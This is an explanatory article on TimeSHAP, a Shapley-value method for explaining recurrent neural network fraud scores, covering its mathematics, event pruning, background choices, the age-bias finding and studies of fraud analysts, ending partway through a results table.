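# TimeSHAP: Feedzai's method for explaining recurrent models

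## Why do recurrent models need their own explanation method?

TimeSHAP is a method for explaining the score that a recurrent neural network gives to a sequence of events. Feedzai tested it on bank fraud, where the reason for an alarm can lie earlier in a customer's history. Suppose an account sends an ordinary amount to an ordinary-looking payee, and the bank's model flags the transfer as probable fraud because the password was changed several events earlier. The password change is a possible sign of account takeover, in which someone gains access to a victim's account and moves money out of it. An analyst who sees only the details of the transfer will find little wrong with it and may approve it.

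Feedzai builds machine-learning systems to stop financial fraud in real time and to detect money laundering. Its *Code* page lists its research group's open-source software, including TimeSHAP and Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing models for bias. Bento, Saleiro, Cruz, Figueiredo and Bizarro (2020), who worked at Feedzai and at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, introduced the method in *TimeSHAP*. They presented a first version at NeurIPS's *HAMLETS* workshop (2020), which covered human involvement in building and evaluating models, and a second at the data-mining conference KDD in 2021. They developed it because, according to Feedzai's *Research Blog*, people need to understand a recurrent model before they can judge whether it relies on spurious correlations or discriminates against certain groups.

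### The hidden state

A recurrent model reads a sequence one event at a time and carries a memory forward. Branco, Abreu and colleagues (2020), in *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection*, describe one that Feedzai built for payment cards. Leaving out the preprocessing, the model does two things when the $i$-th payment on a card arrives:

$$s_i = g(s_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad \hat{y}_i = h(s_i, x_i)$$

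Here $x_i$ holds the features of the current event, $\hat{y}_i$ is the fraud score between 0 and 1, and $s_i$ is the hidden state, a fixed-length vector that stores information from earlier events. The system saves the latest state for each card in a database, fetches it when the next payment comes in, and saves the updated version, so it does not reread old payments.

The update function $g$ is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. For each entry of the hidden state, the GRU computes a gate value $z$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old content stays:

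$$s_i = z_i \odot s_{i-1} + (1 - z_i) \odot s'_i$$

The model computes the candidate $s'_i$ from the new event and the old state, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Where the gate stays close to 1, an entry of the state stays almost unchanged over many events, so a password change can still affect the score several events later. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the other common type of recurrent model, also uses gates to control its memory.

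Fraud detection depends heavily on this memory. In an example from Branco and colleagues, a $10,000 payment may be legitimate for a customer who often spends that much but suspicious for one who has only made small purchases. Timing also matters, since ten identical payments that would look harmless over ten days look suspicious within ten seconds.

Tree-based models, the usual alternative, get their history from "profiles", hand-built summaries such as the number of payments on a card in the last 24 hours. Data scientists take a long time to design profiles, and the system must have them ready within milliseconds. Branco and colleagues turned to recurrent models largely to avoid profiles. This makes predictions harder to explain, because a recurrent model carries history in a hidden state whose entries have no names. An explanation method can credit a profile like any other input, but nobody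 can tell from the entries of a hidden state that a password changed on Tuesday.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

There is a standard way to divide a score among named inputs, and it comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to split a team's winnings among players who contribute in combination. With inputs as the players and the model's score as the winnings, an input's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all orders in which one could add the inputs. For a set $F$ of inputs,

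$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change in score when input $i$ joins them, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

A model might score a transfer using two inputs, its amount and its location. The score is 0.05 with neither input, 0.35 with the amount alone, 0.15 with the location alone and 0.65 with both. The amount adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. The location adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.60, the full increase from 0.05 to 0.65. Of that increase, 0.20 occurs only when both inputs are present, and the Shapley values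 split it evenly between them.

Exact calculation soon becomes hopeless, because $M$ inputs form $2^M$ coalitions. A coalition is a set of inputs left at their real values while all others take background values, uninformative stand-ins such as a feature's average in the training data. (Most models cannot run with an input simply missing.) Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates all the Shapley values at once from a sample of coalitions. It codes each coalition as a string $z$ of ones and zeros, one for a real value and zero for a background value, runs the model on it, and fits a linear surrogate to the resulting scores:

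$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

The constant $\phi_0$ is the base score, the model's score when every input is at its background value, and each $\phi_i$ is the attribution of one input. The fit minimises a weighted squared loss,

$$L = \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl[f(h_x(z)) - g(z)\bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

where $f$ is the model, $h_x(z)$ is the input that the coalition describes and $|z|$ is the number of ones. The weighting kernel $\pi$ makes the fitted coefficients come out as Shapley values. LIME, an earlier method with the same kind of linear surrogate, uses weights that its inventors chose by rule of thumb, and it does not recover them. The kernel favours very small and very large coalitions: with ten inputs, a coalition of one weighs 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014. For the empty and the full coalition the weight is infinite,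 which forces the surrogate to agree with the model exactly at both ends.

In the two-input example, the infinite weights fix $\phi_0$ at 0.05 and the sum of the two attributions at 0.60. Attributions of 0.30 for the amount and 0.10 for the location would fit the single-input coalitions exactly, but they add up to only 0.40. Each of these coalitions has weight one half, so least squares splits the missing 0.20 equally and gives 0.40 and 0.20, as before.

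Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the base score and the attributions add up to the model's score.
- Missingness: an absent input gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that an input's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

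The theorem assumes a fixed rule for filling in removed inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the theorem with that condition and treats the choice of rule as important, since a different rule can give different Shapley values for the same score.

Filling in averages is convenient but relies on strong assumptions. Lundberg and Lee start from the expected score given the inputs that remain, and reach the average-value shortcut by assuming that inputs are independent and the model is linear. A recurrent network is not linear, and the events in one customer's history are seldom independent. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), two Bank of England researchers, show how much dependence can matter in *Explainability in machine learning*. They generated data with 50,000 rows and 50 features, so that they knew the true order of importance, fitted four kinds of model, and repeated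 the exercise 500 times. With independent features, SHAP and three other methods recovered the order almost perfectly. With correlated features, at a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. None of the models was recurrent, and the rankings were compared with the process that generated the data, so some of the disagreement may reflect what the models learned. Still, neighbouring events in a bank account are probably more strongly correlated than the features in this experiment.

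### Where the history goes

The most obvious way to apply KernelSHAP to the flagged transfer is to use the transfer's own features as inputs. The coalitions then differ only in those features, while the hidden state stays fixed. The history is therefore the same in the empty coalition as in the full one, so its effect is included in the base score and not shown separately.

In a hypothetical example, a model scores a transfer 0.90 after its real history, which includes a password change, and 0.10 after an uninformative history. It scores an average event 0.60 after the real history and 0.02 after the uninformative one. KernelSHAP starts from 0.60 and divides the remaining 0.30 among the transfer's features. It gives no credit to the password change, even though the transfer would have scored only 0.10 without the history.

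Ferreira (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks on multivariate time series*, found that the standard SHAP software took a flat table of samples and features as input, so it passed each event to the network as a separate sequence of length one. The hidden state carried nothing from one event to the next, and the attributions no longer added up to the model's real output, which breaks local accuracy. Ferreira changed the code to process each sequence separately and pass the hidden state between events. The attributions then added up to the model's output on a toy dataset of four patients.

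In *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*, Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019) applied that modification to an LSTM that estimated every hour how likely a child in intensive care was to die. The model used 398 features, with data from 9,855 stays at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. KernelSHAP divided each hour's prediction among that hour's inputs while the hidden state stayed frozen. In their illustration, the predicted risk is 0.45 and the base score is 0.15, and changes in the current hour account for the 0.30 difference. The base score is what the model would have predicted with no new measurements, so it includes the effect of everything that happened to the child earlier.

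This division is sensible for a doctor who wants to know why the risk has just jumped. Ho and colleagues also fed the model hour-to-hour changes instead of raw values, so the background value of zero meant that nothing had changed since the last hour. To cover longer periods, they averaged the hourly attributions, but each hour's attributions explain a different prediction, so the average doesn't show how earlier hours contributed to any one prediction. For example, a child's age enters the data as a sizeable value in the first hour and hardly changes afterwards, so the average dilutes whatever it contributed at the start.

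A second remedy is to treat the hidden state as one extra feature, which KernelSHAP can switch between its real value and an uninformative one. History then gets its own score. In the invented case, with the whole transfer counted as a single input for simplicity, history receives 0.69, the average of 0.58 and 0.80, and the transfer receives 0.19. The analyst can now see that the alarm is mostly due to past events, but not whether the cause was a password change, a new device or a run of small payments, because the hidden state gets a single score for all of them.

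Bento and colleagues chose the third remedy, perturbing the whole sequence. They replace inputs in past events as well as in the current one, then rerun the model from the start so that it recomputes its hidden state from the altered history. The password change is then a separate input and can receive an attribution.

Ferreira had considered applying Shapley values to whole events but decided against it. He thought it would be too slow and would mean scoring artificial histories with several gaps, which makes little sense where timing matters. He instead combined two quicker measures, how much the final output changes when one event is left out and how much the output moved when that event arrived, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. On records of 183 patients with ALS, a motor neurone disease, this took about a minute, compared with five hours for the feature attributions. But he chose the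 weights partly by eye, and the results do not add up to the model's score. Leaving out one event at a time also misses redundancy. If either of two password changes would have been enough to trigger the alarm, removing just one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Shapley values avoid this mistake by also scoring histories without either change. Ferreira's concern about artificial histories is harder to dismiss, and it also applies to TimeSHAP, since a past event made of average values may not resemble anything a customer has done.

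### Why only inputs and outputs

TimeSHAP is model-agnostic, meaning it only needs to feed inputs to a model and read the scores. Two other families of methods use the network's internals, and both would have taken less compute.

Attention is a component that gives each past event a weight before the network combines them, and many researchers have read those weights as explanations. Bento and colleagues were wary of this because researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour. Ferreira adds that the weights show only relative importance and don't distinguish events that raised the score from events that lowered it. Attention also has to be part of the model, so a bank that wanted such explanations for a network already in use would have to alter and retrain it. Attention suits Feedzai's card system especially poorly. Branco and colleagues designed that system so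 that each prediction needs only the latest hidden state. They objected to an earlier fraud model that used all the intermediate states, because managing them is a burden when answers are due in milliseconds, and attention over past events would bring back that burden.

Gradient methods measure how steeply the score responds to a small change in each input. They need access to the network's internals and a smooth path from input to score. Some of the card system's inputs have no such path, because Branco and colleagues sort values such as latitude into percentile buckets, where a gradient across a boundary is meaningless, and turn merchant codes into integers before the network receives them. Even where a gradient exists, it can mislead, because a score close to 1 barely responds to small changes. An input that was decisive in raising the score can therefore have a gradient near zero. DeepLIFT,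 a related method that compares each input with a reference value, avoids this problem, but Lundberg and Lee showed that it does not guarantee consistency.

An explainer that needs only a model's inputs and scores also keeps working when the model's architecture changes. Branco and colleagues report that different datasets call for small changes to the architecture, and they tune the number of stacked GRUs and the size of the hidden state to fit the available storage.

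The drawback is computing time. Ferreira's computation took five hours on a machine with 12 processor cores, even though the patient histories had at most 20 visits with 47 features each and the hidden state was only passed along. Perturbing such a history in full would involve up to 940 separate values, and Branco and colleagues trained their fraud models on much longer sequences, with hundreds of events.

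## How does TimeSHAP compute its explanations?

TimeSHAP reduces the number of inputs by dividing credit among whole events or whole features before it assigns credit to individual values. Bento and colleagues write the sequence as a matrix $X$ with $d$ rows and $l$ columns. Each row is a feature, such as the amount, and each column is an event, with the current event in the last column. A second matrix of the same size, $B$, holds the background values. Every column of $B$ contains the same values, the features' averages in the training data.

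A very short bank history with two features and three events might look like this:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 40 & 0 & 900 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 60 & 60 & 60 \\ 0.02 & 0.02 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row is the amount of money moved, and the second is 1 if the password changed and 0 otherwise. This customer made a small payment, changed the password and then made a large transfer.

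### Rows for features, columns for events

TimeSHAP explains features and events in separate runs. For features, a coalition $z$ has $d$ entries, one per row, and the altered sequence is

$$h'_X(z) = D_z X + (I - D_z)B, \qquad D_z = \mathrm{diag}(z)$$

For events, $z$ has $l$ entries, one per column, and the altered sequence is

$$h^*_X(z) = X D_z + B(I - D_z)$$

Here $D_z$ is a square matrix with the entries of $z$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by $D_z$ from the left keeps or removes whole rows, and multiplying from the right does the same to columns. In the example, removing the password feature turns the second row into 0.02, 0.02, 0.02. Removing the second event changes only the middle column, which becomes 60 and 0.02. In both cases, the model processes the altered sequence from the beginning and produces a new score. The rest is ordinary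 KernelSHAP.

The two formulas agree at the extremes. With everything removed both give $B$, and with everything present both give $X$. KernelSHAP's infinite weights force the linear surrogate to match the model at these two points, so its constant and coefficients must satisfy

$$w_0 = f(B), \qquad \sum_i w_i = f(X) - f(B)$$

If the model scores the real history 0.90 and the all-average history 0.03, the event attributions add up to the difference, 0.87, and so do the feature attributions. Both sets divide the same 0.87, so adding them together would count it twice.

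Software has to approximate the infinite weights. *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026), a benchmark of Shapley explanations for data such as human movement, gives each of the two extreme coalitions a weight of one million. The total therefore comes out right even if a small sample of coalitions has produced poor estimates for the individual inputs, so a correct total doesn't show that those estimates are accurate.

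The base score also depends on the length of the history, since it is the model's score for $l$ average events in a row. A customer with 20 past events may therefore have a different base score from one with 200.

### Pruning old events

Each additional event doubles the number of coalitions, and a bank history can have hundreds of events. Bento and colleagues expected most old events to matter little, partly because recurrent models rarely retain much from the distant past. TimeSHAP therefore groups the old events into one block and computes a single attribution for it.

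The pruning algorithm decides where that block ends. It treats the history as a game between two players, an old block and a recent block:

1. Place the boundary just before the current event, so that the old block contains everything earlier.
2. Score four versions of the sequence: with both blocks at average values, with only the old block real, with only the recent block real, and with both real.
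3. Calculate the Shapley value of the old block.
4. If its absolute value is below the pruning tolerance $\eta$, stop and group the old block.
5. Otherwise move the boundary back by one event and repeat. If even the very first event exceeds the tolerance on its own, group nothing.

With only two players, the Shapley value is the average of two differences:

$$w_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(v(\text{old}) - v(\varnothing)) + (v(\text{both}) - v(\text{recent}))\bigr]$$

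Suppose the model gives a score of 0.05 with neither block, 0.06 with the old block alone, 0.80 with the recent block alone and 0.82 with both. The old block adds 0.01 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.015. The recent block gets 0.755, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.77 from 0.05 to 0.82. With a tolerance of 0.025, the algorithm stops here and groups the old events, but with a tolerance of 0.01 it would move the boundary further back in time and try again.

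The search needs at most $2l$ different model runs for a history of $l$ events, because two of the four scores are the same in every round. Grouping $i$ events into one block reduces the number of coalitions by a factor of $2^{i-1}$. If the algorithm groups 53 of 60 events, the event-level calculation has eight inputs (seven recent events and the old block), which makes 256 coalitions instead of about $10^{18}$.

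Pruning saves this much time only when TimeSHAP would otherwise score every coalition. In practice, Bento and colleagues limit it to about 32,000 coalitions, enough to cover every combination of 15 inputs. If pruning reduces 200 events to 30 inputs, about a billion coalitions remain, so TimeSHAP still samples 32,000, as it would without pruning. The estimates become more accurate, but the number of model runs doesn't fall. Bento and colleagues acknowledge this in the workshop version for histories above the limit, although they also promise "exponentially faster execution" in general terms.

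Pruning can still make each run shorter. The block of older events has only two versions, real and average, so a program can compute the hidden state after each version just once and start later runs from that state. The software package accepts a model's hidden state along with its score, and Bento and colleagues highly recommend supplying it because it speeds up the computation.

Reducing the number of event coalitions doesn't make feature explanations easier to compute. With $d$ features, there are still $2^d$ feature coalitions, which is about a thousand for 10 features and a trillion for 40.

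### When the old block hides something

A block's attribution can be small because its events don't matter or because their effects cancel. Suppose a login from an unusual place raised the score by 0.20, a later login from the customer's usual phone lowered it by 0.20, and the effects are additive. A block containing both logins gets zero, so TimeSHAP groups them and the old history looks irrelevant. The algorithm stops before it tries a boundary between the two logins, which would give the older block 0.20.

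*TIMING* (2025) describes a similar "cancel out problem" in tests of explanation methods. If a test removes many time points at once, those that raise the output can offset those that lower it, and a method that correctly identifies both may score poorly. Its remedy is to remove points cumulatively and measure the effect along the way. A similar approach works for pruning. Bento and colleagues continued the search past its stopping point when they plotted the old block's attribution. In the login example, an analyst who did the same would see the curve move away from zero again.

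Redundant events cause a different problem. Suppose a customer's history contains an old password change, a recent login from a new device and a large current transfer, and the score rises by 0.60 as soon as any two of these are present. When the boundary falls just after the password change, the old block adds nothing by itself or to the two recent events, which already produce the full increase. Its Shapley value in the two-player game is zero, so the algorithm groups its events into one input. The event-level calculation that follows can include the recent events one at a time, which makes the three inputs interchangeable, and each receives 0.20. The old block's attribution is then eight times the usual tolerance of 0.025, and the analyst can't tell which event inside it was responsible. The analyst can at least notice the failure, because a block that passed the pruning test should not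 normally receive a large attribution.

The tolerance is an absolute difference in score. A tolerance of 0.025 is small compared with a rise of 0.87, but if a history scores only 0.02 above its base score, the first round may group everything before the current event. Users set the tolerance in the package, and a model that produces very low scores probably needs a lower one.

### Attributions for single cells

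Event and feature attributions don't show which feature mattered at which event. If a transfer and the amount feature both score highly, the cause could be the amount of that transfer or of an earlier one. The KDD version of TimeSHAP therefore adds explanations for single cells, where a cell is one feature at one event.

The paper illustrates this with 60 events and 10 features, or 600 cells. Treating each cell as an input would give $2^{600}$ coalitions, a number with 181 digits. TimeSHAP first runs the event and feature explanations and picks out those whose attributions exceed the relevance threshold $\theta$. It then singles out the cells where a relevant event meets a relevant feature, and groups the rest. In the illustration, pruning groups 53 old events, and two events and three features are relevant:

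| Group | Number of groups | Cells in each |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant feature at a relevant event | 6 | 1 |
| The other features of a relevant event | 2 | 7 |
| A relevant feature at the other recent events | 3 | 5 |
| All remaining cells of recent events | 1 | 35 |
| All cells of the pruned events | 1 | 530 |

With $E^*$ as the set of relevant events and $F^*$ as the set of relevant features, the number of groups is

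$$k = |F^*||E^*| + |F^*| + |E^*| + 2$$

which gives 13 here, and $2^{13}$ is 8,192 coalitions. Within a coalition, all the cells of a group take their real values or all take their averages. The number of groups grows quickly if the threshold lets more events and features through. Four events and six features would make 36 groups and about 69 billion coalitions, so TimeSHAP would have to sample again.

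Bento and colleagues postulate that the important cells lie where relevant events and features cross, and the shortcut depends on this assumption. It can fail when effects cancel. If a large amount raises the score by 0.20 at one event and a small amount lowers it by 0.20 at another, the amount feature may get an attribution near zero, and TimeSHAP will not single out its cells. Their effects are then counted under "the other features" of each event. An analyst can infer from a large attribution for one of these groups that the shortcut has missed something, but two cells that cancel within the same group won't show up in its attribution.

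Sampling single cells without such grouping may work for smaller inputs. Papillon and colleagues calculated attributions twice for three synthetic datasets with 68 cells each, using a different sample of 8,192 coalitions each time. When they replaced the removed cells with zeros, the two sets of attributions had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But TimeSHAP's illustration has almost nine times as many cells.

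Cell attributions also need not add up to the attribution of the feature they belong to. Suppose the score rises by 0.60 only when the amounts of two transfers and the device used for the second are all real. Each of these three cells gets 0.20, so the two amounts get 0.40 in total. In the feature-level calculation, amount and device are both necessary, so they get 0.30 each. Both results are correct Shapley values, but for different sets of players. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about summing a feature's cells over time in *TempShap*, a method that explains forecasting errors cell by cell.

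### Are average events realistic enough?

Ferreira's concern about artificial histories applies to all these calculations. In the opening example, removing the password change leaves an event in which 60 units of money moved and the password changed by 0.02. A history made entirely of such events is even stranger. If one of the features is the time since the previous event, replacing it with an average also changes the timing of the history. A neural network trained only on real histories can behave unpredictably on such inputs, and the attributions then partly reflect that behaviour.

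The problem is worse for categorical inputs, such as event type and transaction type in Feedzai's fraud model, because the average of several category codes has no clear meaning. shapiq, another Shapley value package, by default uses the mean for numbers and the most common value for categories. A TimeSHAP user can do the same, because the package takes the background event as an input. Another common choice, according to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), is a random value from the training data. This avoids impossible values, though the combination of values may still be implausible.

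A more ambitious solution is to predict the removed inputs from those that remain, but this changes what the attributions measure. If a new-device login usually follows a password change, a good predictor will partly restore a removed password change from the login, so the password change gets less credit. Average values don't restore any of the removed event, so they show how the model responds when the event itself changes. Neither method is simply the correct one, and an analyst has to decide which is more useful.

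Papillon and colleagues measured how much this choice of background matters. They built five synthetic datasets for which they could calculate exact Shapley values under both kinds of replacement, and trained up to three classifiers on each, none of them recurrent. They measured error as one minus the correlation between two sets of attributions, so 0 is perfect agreement. On the three datasets without a repeating rhythm, the exact attributions under average values differed from those under predicted values by 0.23 to 0.28 when the inputs were whole time windows. The choice mattered more for single cells, the most detailed explanations, where the gap was 0.31 to 0.33.

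Predicting replacement values helped only when the predictor was good. Judged against the exact values for predicted replacements, one learned predictor had errors of 0.10 to 0.16 for time windows on these datasets, while another had errors of 0.29 to 0.41. TimeSHAP had errors of 0.35 to 0.37, judged against the exact values for average replacements. A likely cause is that Papillon and colleagues added up TimeSHAP's attributions for single time steps to get one figure per window, and such sums need not match the Shapley value of a window. Pruning and sampling may also have contributed. Using zeros as the background values did not, because the average of every input in these datasets is zero, and an exact calculation with zeros had no error. More generally, Papillon and colleagues found that how inputs are grouped matters more than how they are filled in.

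Predicting a whole missing event may also be hard. Papillon and colleagues tested predictors on 12-channel recordings of the heart's electrical activity. With one channel hidden, the predictors' reconstruction had a correlation of about 0.95 with the real signal. When all 12 channels were hidden for a stretch of time, the correlation fell to between 0.05 and 0.10. TimeSHAP's event explanations resemble the second case because they remove every feature of an event at once. Papillon and colleagues recommend simple replacements where no good predictor is available, as long as users interpret the results accordingly.

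Zhao and colleagues found more reassuring results for averages. They explained forecasts of air temperature, the oil temperature of an electrical transformer and exchange rates. For each series, they tested three types of model, including an LSTM, and each forecast used 24 past time steps. They calculated the average position in time of the inputs that mattered, first with training averages as background values and then with a fuller method that averages over many values drawn from the data. The position shifted by a median of 0.3 time steps and at most 1.4. With predicted replacements, it stayed within about one step in eight of the nine cases, but moved by three for the LSTM forecasting exchange rates, the hardest series to forecast.

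This is weaker support for average values than it first appears. Most of the importance profiles were nearly flat, so their average position would be near the middle of the window with almost any replacement value, even if the credit for individual cells changed. Temperatures and exchange rates are also smooth, regularly spaced numbers, for which an average is a plausible reading, whereas bank histories mix logins, password changes and payments at irregular intervals. The agreement is compatible with the MotionBench-XAI results because the overall timing can be stable even when the detailed attributions are not.

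Zhao and colleagues also found signs of trouble with averages. In a synthetic forecasting task where two features were noisy copies of the same signal, the researchers compared the credit the pair received with the accuracy lost when both were removed. The pair received 104 to 109 percent of that loss with cell-level attributions, but 347 percent on average when whole features were treated as inputs, as in TimeSHAP's feature explanations. This may be partly because the coalitions differ, but the researchers also point out that replacing one copy's whole history while keeping the other creates a very unrealistic input.

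The choice of background can determine whether an explanation passes a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked inputs and measures how much the model's error grows. Zhao and colleagues compared a cell-level variant of TimeSHAP, adapted to explain errors, with a ranking based on removing one cell at a time. The TimeSHAP variant did better in 26 of 27 runs when they replaced the deleted cells with averages, but in only 10 when they kept the same rankings and used predicted values instead.

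## What did TimeSHAP show about Feedzai's fraud model?

Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a GRU that detects account takeover. Their data came from a bank and contained about 20 million logins, transactions and enrollments (changes to an account's settings, such as a new password). On the test set, the model caught 79.9% of the fraud (its recall) and wrongly flagged 0.89% of the legitimate cases (its false positive rate).

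The TimeSHAP paper explained only the sequences that the model flagged as fraud, and many of these may have been false alarms. If one case in a thousand were fraudulent, then in a million cases the model would catch 799 of the 1,000 frauds and raise about 8,900 false alarms. The explanations therefore show what makes this model raise an alarm, whether or not the alarm is right. They don't cover the roughly one-fifth of frauds that the model missed.

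TimeSHAP sampled up to 32,000 coalitions for each explanation, with a pruning tolerance of 0.025 and a relevance threshold of 0.1.

### How much of the history mattered

Pruning had these effects:

| | Without pruning | With η = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of events | 138.5 | 14 |
| Average number of events | 182.1 | 32.9 |
| Sequences short enough for exact calculation | 10% | 58.3% |
| Relative standard deviation, workshop version | 1.23 | 0.23 |
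| Relative standard deviation, KDD version | 1.71 | 0.98 |

According to the abstract, pruning can shrink flagged sequences to 10% of their original length. That fits the median, but the average is 18% because some histories stay long. Even after pruning, 41.7% of sequences still need sampled estimates.

The last two rows measure how much those estimates change when TimeSHAP explains the same sequence ten times. The relative standard deviation is the spread of the ten results divided by their average. Pruning cut it by 81% in the workshop version and by 43%, from a higher starting point, in the KDD version. Bento and colleagues don't explain the change. It matters to users of the method because 0.23 means the attributions are fairly repeatable, while 0.98 means the typical spread is about as large as the attribution itself. The higher figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because a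 single average doesn't distinguish variation in small attributions from variation in large ones. An attribution of 0.002 that varies by 0.002 has the same relative deviation as one of 0.2 that varies by 0.2, but only the second would mislead an analyst.

Across the flagged sequences, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average. Taken together with the pruning results, this suggests a model that relies heavily on history, but mostly on recent history. An explanation limited to the current event would have missed more than half of the typical alarm. (A small attribution for the old block may still hide effects that cancel.)

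Individual alarms can differ widely from that average, as two cases show. Sequence A has a score of 0.57 and sequence B a score of 0.84. In sequence B, a pattern of enrollment, login and transaction drives the score. This pattern fits an account takeover, in which someone changes the account's settings, logs in and moves money. The current transaction adds only 0.001, because the earlier events had already led the model to score the account as compromised.

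Leaving out only the current transaction might also change the score very little, because the earlier events had already pushed it close to its maximum. Shapley values are less prone to this problem with redundant events, so 0.001 is better evidence that the transaction itself had little in it that the model associates with fraud. An analyst still can't use the value to decide whether to block the payment. The model may be right to give a high score to everything that happens after a takeover, or it may still be counting suspicious activity that the customer has since cleared up, and the attributions would look the same in both cases.

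The type of event, the type of transaction and the client's age were prominent features. TimeSHAP also revealed two constant features. A constant feature always equals its training average, so replacing it with that average changes nothing and its attribution is zero. This helped the model's maintainers, who could drop two inputs that carried no information. But it is a weak test of TimeSHAP, because any method that replaces inputs with averages would find the same two features, and so would a simple check of the data.

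Bento and colleagues also point out that the important events and features match what fraud analysts regard as signs of account takeover. That makes the explanations plausible, but there was no ground truth to compare them with. A plausible explanation can still be wrong about the model, and if the model has learned something odd, an accurate explanation may look odd too. The study used one private dataset, which outsiders can't re-analyse. It also didn't run another explainer on the same sequences, so a method that needs less computation might have picked out the same enrollment and login.

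### The client's age

The client's age received an attribution of 0.090, which Bento and colleagues took as a hint of discriminatory reasoning. An audit then found that the model had a higher false positive rate for older clients. This is probably the study's most valuable result, because the explanation pointed to a problem that people could check independently. But the paper describes the audit in one sentence without figures, so readers can't tell how much higher the rate was.

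The attribution means that the client's real age raised the score by about 0.09 compared with an average age. That alone would not have proved discrimination. A model could behave this way because fraudsters target older people more often, in which case age helps it to find victims. The figure also depends on which sequences were explained. Age might raise some clients' scores and lower others', but TimeSHAP explained only flagged sequences, and clients whose scores are raised are more likely to be flagged.

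A low attribution for age would not have shown that the model was unbiased either. If Feedzai had removed age from the inputs, its attribution would have been zero by definition, but other features that vary with age could still have produced the same pattern. Feedzai's slide deck *CRAI Keynote Responsible AI the TRUST Framework* (2025) warns that removing protected attributes makes matters worse, because developers can no longer measure the bias.

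Even the audit result has more than one possible cause. For a group with fraud rate $p$, the false positive rate follows from the model's recall and its precision, the share of alarms that are real fraud:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \cdot \text{recall}$$

Suppose the model catches 80% of fraud in both age groups, and one in ten of its alarms is correct in each. If 0.4% of older clients' transactions and 0.1% of younger clients' are fraudulent, the false positive rates are 2.9% and 0.7%. An older client's legitimate transaction is then about four times as likely to be flagged, even though an alarm is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

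Feedzai's researchers have seen this effect in experiments. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal and colleagues (2022) tested six types of model on fraud in bank account applications. When one group had four times the fraud rate of the other, the models produced disproportionately many false positives for that group and missed a larger share of the other group's fraud. Simple changes to the training data could balance the error rates under some kinds of data bias but failed in more complicated settings. So if older clients in the takeover data were victims more often, deleting the age feature might leave much of the gap. Retraining the model without age and repeating the audit would show how much of it remains.

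The result of a full audit could also depend on the fairness metric used. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (2024), an audit based on public synthetic data, found that some metrics showed significant bias only after normalisation, because fraud is rare. For instance, if two groups have false positive rates of 0.8% and 1.2%, the difference is only 0.4 percentage points, but the second group's rate is 50% higher.

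### Do explanations help fraud analysts?

Bento and colleagues did not measure whether TimeSHAP changed anyone's decisions. Feedzai has measured this for other explanation methods in a series of studies that began during TimeSHAP's development, and the results are discouraging.

The first was *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors include TimeSHAP's lead author. Three professional analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer that the retailer's deployed model, a variant of a random forest, could not classify with confidence. They saw only the transaction data at first, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation of the score too. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, as calculated by SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models.

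Seeing the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, since the researchers had set the share of fraudulent transactions at half. When the analysts also saw explanations, their accuracy was between 57% and 60%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. They were most accurate when they saw neither the score nor an explanation.

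Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai suspected that the artificial set-up had distorted these results. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), they ran a new study with the same retailer and the same three analysts, using transactions the analysts had not seen. This time 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, the true rate among payments sent for review. Analysts could also pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each condition covered 500 transactions, compared with 200 or 300 in the first study.

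The researchers changed their main measure from accuracy to the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the transaction's value and the cost of a wrongly blocked sale at 0.8 times its value. They also added two placebos, in which analysts saw either randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

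| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Revenue lost | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
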